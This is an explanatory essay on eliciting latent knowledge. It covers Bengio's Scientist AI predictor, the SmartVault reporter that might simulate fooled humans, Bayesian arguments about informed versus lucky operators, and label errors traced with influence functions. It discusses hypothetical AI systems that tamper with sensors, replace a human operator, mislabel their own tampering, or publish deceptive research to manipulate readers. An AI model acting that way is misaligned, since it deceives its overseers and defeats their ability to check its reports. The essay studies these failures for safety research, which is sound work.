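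The benefit is easiest to see with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is flat. Then

P(flat | said) / P(round | said) = [P(said | flat) / P(said | round)] × [P(flat) / P(round)]

If the society would make this claim whatever the Earth's shape, the fraction in the first square brackets is 1 and the odds stay the same, however often the society repeats it. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model trained in the ordinary way on an internet full of such text would come to output the claim that the Earth is flat. A model that weighed evidence this way would also discount the judgement of an observer whom a perfect photograph would fool, and rely on the other information it had about the actions.

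Scientist AI's predictor differs from the SmartVault's in that it assigns probabilities to statements as well as forecasting what sensors will record. Given a context x, it estimates the probability of a statement y:

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ is a broad prior, meaning the probabilities before any data come in. It might give higher probability to causal models with short descriptions. Dₙ is the contextualised dataset of n records, and Pₙ is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from P₀ and Dₙ. Q is the neural network's approximation to Pₙ.

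Few of the records are factual observations, so the predictor might get little practice with plain statements of fact. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second model, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that might account for the data. Whenever the data contain "A wrote X", the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. The predictor then has to give X a probability and use it in predicting what A wrote, so training also adjusts its estimate of X. After training, a user can ask the predictor whether the diamond is on the pedestal rather than whether someone would say it is.

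### Whether "X is true" will mean X

A variable named "the diamond is on the pedestal" is useful only if the model uses it to represent whether the diamond is actually there. Christiano and colleagues warned that a net could keep the old names but change their meanings. Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the right meaning. First, facts cause beliefs, which cause statements, so one fact about a chemical compound can explain what many people write about it. Second, a wrong meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a meaning peculiar enough to fit them all should take longer to describe.

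These are good reasons to think that "diamond" will not come to mean eggs. They are less convincing against the human simulator's interpretation, in which "X is true" means something like "well-informed people believe X". Such a belief causes people to write X more directly than X itself does, and it survives paraphrase and translation equally well. The two interpretations give different answers when a measurement contradicts what everybody had believed. The data will contain many such corrections, which should help, but none for tampering that nobody ever discovers. The model would have to generalize to those cases from the mistakes that people did find.

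Bengio and colleagues present the two claims as assumptions that researchers should test in any working system. They suggest checking whether the model distinguishes "X" from "someone says X" in otherwise identical questions, and whether its answers stay consistent under translation and contradiction. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the programme, Bengio was asked which part might prove hard and picked this one. Bengio had arguments that the meanings should not drift but could not completely rule out drift.

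### What the 2026 work proves

In the talk, Bengio aims for a predictor whose confident answers people can trust, but does not claim to have solved ELK. The predictor would sort statements into true, false and unknown. At worst, it would answer "unknown" when it had the information to say more, and a safety check can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so Bengio would rephrase them as statements about probability. For example, "The probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is definitely true or false if it refers to the probability that follows from the prior and the data.

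Bengio and colleagues define a set of overconfident answers. With a tolerance of 0.1, an answer is overconfident if Q is above 95% while Pₙ is below 90%, or if Q is below 5% while Pₙ is above 10%. They prove that such answers become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that Q approaches Pₙ on nearly all the questions users will ask, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. A human simulator that confidently reported the diamond safe would violate the assumption, so the proof does not show that training will avoid producing one. Pₙ can also be wrong if the data contain too little information about transistors. And a network that has inferred that somebody tampered with the camera but answers "unknown" still counts as cautious.

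Their main theorem concerns safety and does not require a full solution to ELK. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor is "dangerous" if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk beyond a chosen limit. The theorem says that at every step of training

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss. C bounds how many times larger training can make that share. Once C exists, the inequality follows from simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small.

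Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated misjudgements. They imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail must wrongly approve 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

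The human simulator shows why independence matters. A single rule, "judge the risk as a person would", produces an error on every plan that fools people, so the errors are not independent. Training might also favour this rule because it accounts for so much of what people write, which would make C large. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because their training never rewards a predictor for how its answers affect the world. That removes one reason for a predictor to mislead people, but a human simulator can arise without that reward. In this design, protection against it has to come from contextualisation and from "X is true" keeping its meaning, and the theorem does not prove either one.

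There is also no finished system yet on which to check this. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice and fear it will come too late to matter. Bengio and colleagues intend to train the predictor from scratch, but they suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data could provide earlier evidence.

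## Simulated surprise: what the reporter says about events people would find improbable

Labels from an operator stop helping when an attack relies on something no person understands, such as the transistor effect that corrupts the camera's memory. In a footnote about that attack, Christiano and colleagues consider how a human operator could have carried it out. The operator could not have planned it, so they probably found it by luck and would know no more about the damage than an observer does. A reporter that predicts the operator's answer would therefore simulate a person "just as surprised as the observer" and report that the camera is working.

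The word "surprised" is odd here because the video looks normal and people have noticed nothing. They would be surprised only if they opened the vault and found the pedestal empty.

Christiano and colleagues then partly withdraw the argument. They say that anyone who allows for realistic doubts about their own model of the situation should not consider luck the most likely explanation. But they find it very plausible that a trained reporter would behave as if it were, because the reporter will never have encountered anything so improbable. They also suspect that the best explanation could be worse than luck.

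The argument matters most for a reporter that can use more than human concepts. If a reporter is limited to the human Bayes net, the transistor attack looks harmless and the question of luck doesn't arise. But a reporter trained to predict labels might use everything in the predictor, including the information that these actions corrupt the camera's memory. To predict the label, it would then have to infer who would have taken such actions and what that person would have believed about them.

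### A lucky operator or an informed one

A made-up example shows how this inference should work. The vault has 40 switches, each either on or off, so there are about a trillion settings. Exactly one of them triggers the transistor effect. An operator who has never heard of the effect is equally likely to choose any setting, so the chance of choosing that one is about 10⁻¹². Such small probabilities are easier to compare as surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of an event's probability. A one-in-a-thousand event has a surprisal of about 10 bits, while choosing the triggering setting has a surprisal of 40 bits, one for each switch.

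Before it sees the setting, the reporter is almost certain that the operator knows nothing about the effect. It allows a probability of one in a million that whoever set the switches did know, and it expects such a person to use the effect one time in ten. Bayes' rule then gives

P(knew | setting) / P(did not know | setting) = [0.1 / 10⁻¹²] × [10⁻⁶ / 1] = 10⁵

The reporter should now consider it 100,000 times more likely that somebody knew than that the operator was lucky. The likelihood ratio, 0.1 / 10⁻¹², compares how probable what happened is under each explanation. The reporter began with about 20 bits against knowledge, and the setting supplied about 37 bits in its favour.

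The result holds even with a much lower prior. If the reporter had put the chance of knowledge at one in a billion, the odds would still be 100 to 1 in favour of knowledge. The number of settings that work also matters. If 100,000 of the trillion settings triggered the effect, an ignorant operator would hit one by chance once in every ten million tries. That equals the reporter's probability that somebody knew about the effect and used it, so the two explanations would be equally likely. Luck is a reasonable explanation for damage that people easily do by accident, but a poor one for an attack that needs all forty switches to be exactly right.

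### Unlikely events and fishy ones

Every setting of the switches, including the harmless ones, has a probability of about 10⁻¹² if the operator chooses at random. If improbability alone were evidence of secret knowledge, the reporter would have to flag every operator every night.

The likelihood ratio prevents this. Suppose an informed person who decides not to use the effect sets the switches at random. This person's chance of choosing a particular harmless setting is then 0.9 × 10⁻¹², almost the same as an ignorant operator's. The setting carries 40 bits of surprisal under either explanation, so the surprisal cancels in the ratio. The ratio is 0.9, and the odds that somebody knew stay at about one in a million.

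The philosopher MacAskill, in *Are we living at the hinge of history*, describes this as the difference between an unlikely event and a fishy one. If somebody shuffles a pack of cards and deals them out, the chance of any particular order is 1 in 52!, or about 1 in 10⁶⁸. A jumbled order gives no reason to doubt the shuffle, because no other reasonably plausible explanation makes that order likely. If the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, there is such an explanation, which is that nobody shuffled them:

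P(not shuffled) × P(perfect order | not shuffled) ≫ P(shuffled) × P(perfect order | shuffled)

Large likelihood ratios are common in everyday life. Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at most one to a million, yet a person who has just heard the name would probably bet on it at 20 to 1. Hearing the name therefore raised the odds by a factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits. A reporter that rules out updates this large will get ordinary conversations wrong.

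People seem to reason this way without doing the arithmetic. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001) argue in *Randomness and Coincidences* that people's judgements about coincidences make sense as judgements about what process produced an event, not about how probable the event was. A good simulation of a human observer would include this habit, so it could report something suspicious if the camera failed just as a thief arrived, even if nobody could explain the connection. But the transistor attack leaves a normal video and actions that look arbitrary to people, so the simulated observer would notice no coincidence and give no warning.

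### Allowing for a mistaken model

The probability of 10⁻¹² depends on the reporter's being right about the operator. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a similar point about scientific reports on catastrophic risks. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument,

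P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it is. The chance of both is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flawed argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

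Ord and colleagues think the chance of a flaw is, if anything, higher than one in a thousand. They cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

In the vault, the same sum gives 10⁻¹² + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. Allowing for an informed person makes the setting 100,000 times more probable and lowers its surprisal from 40 bits to 23. A calibrated reporter's probabilities match how often things happen, so events it assigns a 90% probability happen nine times in ten. To be calibrated about settings like this one, the reporter has to allow for an informed person, which makes the lucky-operator explanation negligible. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they say that luck is not really the most likely explanation.

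The allowance makes little difference in ordinary cases. Ord and colleagues observe that it might change a probability of 10% to 10.001%. A reporter that never made the allowance could therefore do almost as well in training.

### When the labeller has been replaced

Even if the reporter rejects the explanation that the operator was lucky, it may not answer honestly, because its answer also depends on who it infers set the switches. If it infers that a person discovered the transistor effect and used it on purpose, it should predict the label "the camera has been tampered with". But Christiano and colleagues suggest that the best explanation may be that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI now makes the decisions. Such an AI would have no obvious reason to label its own tampering honestly.

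The constructed example can include this possibility. It has a one-in-a-million chance that somebody knew. Suppose that, if somebody did know, there is a 90% chance it was an AI that had replaced the operator and a 10% chance it was a person who had discovered the effect. Suppose also that either would use the effect one time in ten.

| Who set the switches | Probability before seeing the setting | Chance of this setting | Probability afterwards | Label |
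|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator who does not know of the effect | Almost 1 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001% | The camera is working |
| A person who has discovered the effect | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 10% | The camera has been tampered with |
| An AI that has replaced the operator | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 90% | The camera is working |

The setting rules out luck but cannot distinguish between the two remaining explanations. Both predict it equally well, so their odds stay at nine to one. A calibrated predictor of labels would therefore report a 90% chance that the camera is working, even though it has the information that the camera is not. If the odds were reversed, it would report a 90% chance of tampering, so its answer about the camera depends on how it models the labeller.

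This explanation is also partly true, because a more capable AI has chosen the actions when the strong AI runs the vault. But the reporter is predicting the label, and the owner wants to know about the camera. A direct translator could answer the owner without a theory about who chose the plan.

### Who could have written this?

The same difficulty arises for language models. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider what people could safely do with a powerful predictive model if nobody had solved ELK. They propose conditioning the model on an observation, such as the title of a research paper, and having it predict the rest. The model then has to infer what kind of world would contain that observation, including who wrote the paper.

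An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was most likely played by brilliant people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, suppose somebody asks a model for a complete solution to AI alignment dated one year from now. People are unlikely to produce one so soon, so the model may assign the highest probability to a deceptive AI having published the "solution" to manipulate its readers. It would then predict what such an AI would write, and that prediction could be dangerous even if the model were much less capable than the AI it was imitating.

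This can happen even if the training data contain no text by such an AI, because the model only needs to treat such an AI as possible. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the less likely humans are to write the requested text, the more likely other explanations become, and they derive a rough limit from this. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a malign superintelligence already existing, and suppose that such a system would almost certainly fake whatever observation people condition on. If the observation has a probability below p under the ordinary explanation, the model should attribute it to the superintelligence.

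The limit rests on the strong assumption that a system able to fake any observation would fake this one, which it might not. Hubinger and colleagues note that a lower chance of faking the observation lowers the limit accordingly. The limit also depends on the model's own probabilities, which people may not know. An owner could think a plan only slightly unusual when the model assigns it a lower probability than a takeover.

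More hopefully, a model given alignment research that is too good for the present might infer that it is predicting a world in which human research is further along. This would make the observation less strange and limit how bizarre the predictions become. In the vault example, the corresponding inference, that a person has discovered the transistor effect, leads to the correct label.

Current models can make inferences about authors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020, none of which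 was ever public.

Unfamiliar authors were much harder to identify, and Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of the 91 stories by authors unknown to it. Models usually mistook writing by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. A reporter that made the same kind of mistake might attribute an attack by an unfamiliar sort of agent to the most similar familiar one, such as an ordinary operator. Because Desai and colleagues asked their models directly about authorship, their results are good evidence that a model could work out who produced a label, but weaker evidence that it would do so when its task is only to predict the label.

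### Why training leaves the answer open

A training set of N cases will seldom contain evidence that favours a false explanation by a factor much larger than N, so training may not teach the reporter to handle more extreme cases correctly.

Suppose that every training case comes from an ordinary operator, and compare the ordinary explanation with a rival one. For each case, the likelihood ratio is P(case | rival) / P(case | ordinary). Its average over the cases that ordinary operators produce is

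Σ P(case | ordinary) × [P(case | rival) / P(case | ordinary)] = Σ P(case | rival) ≤ 1

If the average ratio is at most 1, the chance that a case has a ratio of K or more is at most 1/K, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. The expected number of such cases among N is therefore at most N/K. In the constructed example, K is 10¹¹, so we would expect at most 0.00001 such cases in a million training cases.

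A case could also have a huge ratio because the rival explanation was true. But the one-in-a-million prior expresses the reporter's doubt, not the fraction of training cases that involve somebody who knows about the transistor effect. If nobody has discovered the effect, no such cases will appear however much data people collect.

Even if the prior did match how often such people turn up, mistakes would add very little to the average loss. Suppose the correct label is "tampered with" and the reporter gives it a probability of one in 100,000. If the loss is the surprisal of the correct label, it is about 17 bits for this case. But the setting comes up once in ten million cases, so the mistake adds less than two millionths of a bit to the average loss, and gradient descent would do almost nothing to correct it.

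Introductions like the one in Xu's example provide factors of 20 million all the time, but those factors favour one name over others. The ordinary explanation, that a person is giving their real name, is usually true, and a model can learn this from many different names. The transistor attack is different because the model has to learn when to give up an ordinary explanation that has held in every case so far. It may have practice with milder examples, such as a coin that lands heads ten times in a row. Bayes' rule is the same at every scale, so a reporter that had learned the rule could extrapolate correctly from those examples to 10⁻¹². A reporter that had learned an approximation good enough for one-in-a-thousand events might not, and the two would have almost the same training loss.

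The same risk exists in software. Ord and colleagues mention a widely used search procedure in Java's standard libraries that contained a bug nobody found for nine years. The bug appeared only when the procedure searched very large lists, so its good performance on shorter lists did not reveal it.

Developers could try to fill the gap by adding invented, extremely improbable cases to the training data. The model might then learn how to answer invented cases, which is useful only if it treats real ones the same way. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar problem with prompts. A model may treat a sufficiently unlikely observation as something a person made up to get a prediction. It could still predict what would happen if the observation were real, as people want, or it could predict how the person would continue the prompt. The researchers doubt that developers can always hide that an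 observation is artificial, because some features of the world are much easier to check than to fake.

Which of these the model does depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of training to find some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues think the useful behaviour is quite plausible, and expect developers to work for it because a model that merely extends prompts has little commercial value. Developers have a weaker incentive to do the same for the reporter, because one that simulates a fooled operator still gives sensible answers on everything its customers can check.

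Christiano and colleagues raise a related worry about models that reason about how to achieve a low training loss. A sufficiently powerful one could probably tell whether an input could have appeared in training. If the input could not have appeared, no answer would affect the loss, so the model's reasoning would no longer favour any particular answer. They think it quite possible that such a model would then generalise in some pathological way. This adds another possibility to the lucky operator and the replaced labeller. A reporter could recognise that nobody will ever label the case, and its training would then give little indication of its answer.

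### Honest answers about things people cannot understand

An honest reporter would not have to explain the transistor effect. Christiano and colleagues would accept an answer that the camera's memory changed by chance, or that something happened to it for reasons beyond human understanding. "Chance" here covers everything people treat as noise instead of modelling. Either answer would be enough for the owner to reject the plan. Saying that nothing happened to the camera would be plainly wrong.

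They illustrate the difference with two questions that Alice asks Bob. First she asks for a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob picks 7. In fact, tiny machines in his brain made him say 7 by changing the electric field in a neuron. People expect no explanation of his choice beyond randomness, so the reporter may say that it was random. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob answers "Paris". People explain this by assuming that Bob knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and now works out the answer and makes him say it, the reporter must not say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school.

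When a video shows a diamond on a pedestal, people ordinarily assume that the diamond is there and a working camera is recording it. Christiano and colleagues list ways this kind of explanation can fail for a video of happy people: the data may not come from the camera, the camera may be pointing at a moving picture, or the people may be actors or automata built to look human. In each case the video could have shown almost anything, and it looks normal only because somebody made it look that way. The reporter must disclose that somebody arranged this, but it can omit how.

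The standard becomes less clear when people's own concepts are mistaken. Suppose people believe miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI correctly understands viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI may say that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever actually causes such illnesses to occur together. But if someone had poisoned the guests, that answer would be wrong, even though people would see the same pattern of illness. Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake about miasma as a clear failure of a training strategy, because the concept is too vague for definite answers.

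A direct translator will sometimes have to give answers that people find almost impossible to believe. In the human Bayes net, it is extremely improbable that a camera would show a perfect diamond while failing in a way people don't know about. A developer who rejected implausible answers would therefore reject the true one and push the reporter back towards saying that the camera is working, which is what people would conclude from the video.

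If "by chance" is an acceptable explanation, some kinds of manipulation can also go unreported. The reporter has to distinguish a world where people are safe from one where they are dead and only look alive on camera, but it does not have to distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist and carefully picks a ten-second advertisement to show a viewer. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong, and the reporter may attribute the change to chance.

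Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with this separately, by asking what the viewer would believe after watching other advertisements that seemed equally harmless. If nearly all those versions of the viewer think the paperclips are a bad idea, the unusual result is suspicious, much as a perfectly ordered pack of cards is. But an unusual result can also be the right one. Most of the gas mixtures people could breathe might slowly drive them mad, and ordinary air would be the exception. An AI that trusted the most common outcome would conclude that people ought to go mad. They would therefore also have the AI favour the conditions to which people are adapted.

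## Label errors and rare training cases

The baseline strategy depends on people labelling only cases they can understand, so that the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well. But people make mistakes even on easy cases. Suppose in one training case a thief leaves a good replica on the pedestal, and the labeller marks the diamond as safe. The human simulator predicts this mistake and has almost no loss, while training penalises the direct translator for reporting the theft. One such label is enough to make the simulator fit the training data better than the translator does.

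Christiano and colleagues say that leaving the choice to inductive bias therefore requires, in some sense, zero systematic error. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had treated this as the main obstacle, because the best possible predictor of the labels would always work by modelling the person who gave them. Friedl and colleagues later proved a theorem along these lines for evaluators whose mistakes a model can learn.

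### Slips and systematic mistakes

Random labelling errors do not affect which reporter training selects. If a labeller presses the wrong key, the label has nothing to do with what the video shows, so neither reporter can predict it and both have the same loss. Systematic mistakes favour the simulator because they follow from the evidence. Most people who saw the replica would make the same mistake, so a model of people can predict it.

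Adding labellers reduces only the errors they make independently. If five people each slip independently in one case in a hundred, a majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases, but if the replica fools all five, they will agree on the wrong label. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction between noise, which enough sampling overcomes, and systematic error, which requires asking different questions to avoid.

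Whether an error is systematic depends on what information the reporter has. If labellers make more slips late in a shift, a reporter with access to the time can partly predict them. Labels also reflect harmless habits. If people say "ten minutes" for anything between eight and twelve, a simulator that copies the habit will match their labels better than a translator that reports "nine".

### The margin of error

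Suppose developers find a regulariser that favours the direct translator. Training then minimises

total(f) = average loss of f on the labels + λ × penalty(f)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Let the translator's penalty be B bits lower than the simulator's. Let each confident human error cost the translator C bits more than the simulator, and let ε be the fraction of labels with such errors. The translator has the lower total as long as εC < λB, so the preference flips at

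ε\* = λB / C

If each bit of penalty halves a reporter's prior probability, Bayes' rule gives λ = 1/N for N training cases. The flip then happens at an error rate of ε\* = B / (CN), which is B/C errors in total, however large the dataset is.

For example, suppose both reporters give their answers a probability of 99.9%. A label that contradicts the translator then costs it about 10 bits.

| Translator's advantage | Errors that cancel it | Flip rate with 10,000 cases | Flip rate with a billion cases |
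|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 bits | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |

Christiano and colleagues mention error rates of 1/10,000 and 10⁻⁹ for datasets of these sizes. These rates correspond to the first row, where a single error cancels the advantage. A stronger bias would tolerate more errors, but nobody knows how strong a bias can be achieved.

Developers could increase λ, but raising it too far will make training select a cruder reporter that answers badly and has a very low penalty. Making the translator less confident doesn't help either. At 90% confidence, its loss would fall by about 7 bits for each label error, but would rise by about 1,500 bits in total across the correct labels in a set of 10,000.

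All of this assumes that the bias favours the translator. In Christiano's made-up example, predicting human answers took 9,000 fewer bits than answering honestly, and with a bias like that even perfect labels would produce the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat inductive bias as a more fundamental problem than data errors. That ranking makes sense, but a bias towards the translator that is barely strong enough with perfect labels would be of little use with a billion real ones.

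### Forgiving losses, critics and smaller datasets

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the error rate or tolerate more errors. One is to stop penalising reporters for failing to match people's exact words. For each answer A, the system generates an alternative A′. A gets a loss of 1 if a person considers it unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise. "Nine minutes" and "ten minutes" would both get 0, so a simulator would gain nothing by copying people's choice between them.

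A loss that penalises only unambiguous errors works badly for probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance was not unambiguously wrong. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have the reporter answer questions about one definite state of affairs, sampled from the predictor. "The diamond is in the room" is then either right or wrong, and developers can estimate probabilities by drawing many samples. But this loss does not prevent the reporter from learning labellers' confident mistakes. A labeller who is sure that the replica is the diamond will judge "the diamond is gone" to be unambiguously worse than "the diamond is safe".

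To catch mistakes that labellers are confident about, developers could train an AI critic to point out ways a label might be wrong. A labeller who then becomes unsure abstains, and the case drops out of the training data. Labellers can abstain often, as long as enough cases remain in which they are confident and almost never wrong. Christiano and colleagues think an error rate of 10⁻⁹ is not an extraordinary demand in such cases. They also expect criticism to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude.

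They may be right about scenes as simple as a diamond in an ordinary room, but that would be very hard to confirm. If a perfect checker examines n labels and finds no errors, one can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion checked labels, more than the dataset contains. Critics also have to persuade people, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead them to make systematic errors when checking the work of more capable models.

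A critic can also be too persuasive. Christiano and colleagues concede that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might make people doubt anything, which would leave no labels to train on. They hope that debate or amplification would prevent this manipulation. UK AISI proposes a version of debate that limits how much one side can dispute. Alice argues for a claim and Bob against it. Bob chooses a rule that marks the human judge's answers to at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable, and he may replace those answers with his own. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold whichever ε-fraction of the judge's answers were wrong.

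A small fraction of all questions may include every question that matters. A commenter on the post gives the example of a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could replace all of them. Similarly, labellers who are wrong about one in a million everyday scenes could still be wrong about every replica.

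Another way to tolerate a higher error rate is to learn from fewer examples. In the formula above, reducing the dataset from a billion cases to 10,000 makes the tolerable rate 100,000 times higher. But some ways of learning from fewer examples favour the simulator. For example, sharing parameters with the predictor also gives the reporter access to the predictor's model of people. And because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, picking out one of 2^K equally plausible translators still takes at least K labels. Christiano and colleagues expect the hardest cases to be those where the translator is complex compared with the predictor, which are also the cases that need the most data.

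### Tracing an answer back to its labels

Checking a billion labels with extreme care would be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the few that matter most. If the inductive bias favours the translator but a handful of errors lead training to produce the simulator, those errors should strongly affect the reporter's answers wherever the two disagree. Developers could keep some cases of disagreement out of the training set, such as attacks devised by a human operator, and work out which training labels affect the reporter's answers to them. They could then relabel those training examples more carefully or discard them.

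Influence functions estimate such effects without retraining the model. Statisticians introduced them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. For a training case x and any quantity F that depends on the trained parameters θ, such as the loss on the held-out cases,

influence of x on F = −∇F(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, θ)

The gradient ∇ℓ(x, θ) gives the rate at which the loss on x changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. The result is an estimate of how fast F would change if training gave x slightly more weight. If giving x more weight would raise the held-out loss, x may be mislabelled.

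Suppose a model's only parameter is the number it predicts for every case. Nine labels are 0 and one is 10, so with a squared-error loss the model predicts their average, 1. The influence of the odd label on the prediction is 10 − 1 = 9, while that of each ordinary label is −1. Removing one of ten cases is like reducing its weight by 0.1, so the formula estimates that without the odd label the prediction would fall by 0.9, to 0.1. Retraining would give 0, so the estimate is slightly off, but it still shows which label raised the prediction.

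In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested influence functions on systematic label errors. They trained a reward model to score answers, using 15,000 choices people had made between pairs of answers. In one experiment they changed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more flattering answer. With 171 trusted examples to test against, a changed label had a higher influence score than an unchanged one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 80% when they changed labels to favour longer answers. Fifty trusted examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted examples from another dataset, the result fell to 62%.

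Min and colleagues then applied the method to labels they had not changed. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, 38 to be right and 15 to be ties. Among 100 random labels, they judged 13 to be wrong. The method is useful for finding errors, but it is far from reducing them to one in a billion. These labels record which of two chatbot answers is more helpful, which is partly a matter of taste, so labels about diamonds should start with a much lower error rate.

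Computation is probably not the main obstacle. Min and colleagues needed about 11 hours to process 100,000 cases. At that rate, a billion cases would take one machine about 13 years, or a thousand machines about five days. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, applied influence functions to models with up to 70 billion parameters and datasets of up to 3.8 million examples. Checking the estimates takes more computation because it requires retraining without the suspect data. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for such checks in a study of how small language models learn grammar.

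The accuracy of influence functions is a bigger concern. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that teach a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then tested whether influence functions picked out those sentences. On average, these sentences did have more influence than others. But for individual facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both things that the fact connected, such as Paris and France. Many of the rest mentioned only one. Larger models may give better results, but Sindlinger and colleagues warn that people could remove the wrong data.

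They also mention that the effect of removing one example can miss the effect of removing a group. This could be a serious problem for the reporter. Suppose the translator has an advantage of 45 bits, and six label errors each favour the simulator by 10 bits. The simulator is then ahead by 15 bits, and would still be ahead by 5 if any one error were removed. A method that tests labels one at a time would find that none of them changes the outcome, although removing any two would. Influence functions also assume that the parameters shift smoothly, but a switch from one reporter to the other might be abrupt. They should work better if the trained network mixes the two and each error shifts the mixture a little.

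### Rare cases that look like errors

The labels that seem most suspicious may also be the most valuable. When an operator covers the lens perfectly and then labels the diamond as gone, the label is correct but contradicts everything an observer can see, so it penalises the human simulator.

| What happened | Label | Direct translator's loss | Human simulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the labeller presses the wrong key | Gone | High | High |
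| A replica fools the labeller | Safe | High | Low |
| An operator secretly covers the lens and labels the case | Gone | Low | High |

Developers might discard every label on which the current reporter has a high loss. This removes the mistakes about replicas if the reporter is already a direct translator, but filtering with a human simulator keeps those mistakes and removes the operator's correct labels. The filter therefore reinforces whichever reporter the developers already have. Developers can avoid this circularity by judging labels by their influence on trusted held-out cases, if those cases include some that fool people.

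Relabelling suspect cases helps the translator much more than discarding them, if somebody can find out what really happened. In the earlier arithmetic, if each correct label on a case that fools people penalises the simulator by C bits, m such labels raise the number of errors the translator can tolerate from B/C to B/C + m. Suppose the two reporters disagreed on all 47 wrongly labelled and 38 correctly labelled cases in Min and colleagues' top 100. Discarding all 85 would have improved the translator's margin by only 9 errors. Correcting the 47 and keeping the 38 would have improved it by 94, because each correction removes an error and adds a correct label.

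Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why an algorithm cannot easily sort these cases by itself. Large datasets contain many small subgroups, such as a bird species photographed from an unusual angle, and some appear only once. An algorithm cannot tell from one example whether it represents a subgroup common enough to matter or is an extreme outlier. In a typical case with 50,000 examples, about 17% are one of a kind, and an algorithm that ignores them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. Accurate learning therefore requires memorising rare labels, including some wrong ones. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this account with influence estimates and found that memorisation significantly improved accuracy on standard image benchmarks.

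A direct translator could limit the damage from a wrong label by memorising it as an exception and answering honestly everywhere else. Specifying one case among a billion takes about 30 bits, so if the penalty measures description length, no single error should add much more than that to the translator's penalty. But a simulator could memorise the operator's labels in the same way, so a few of them would do little to rule it out.

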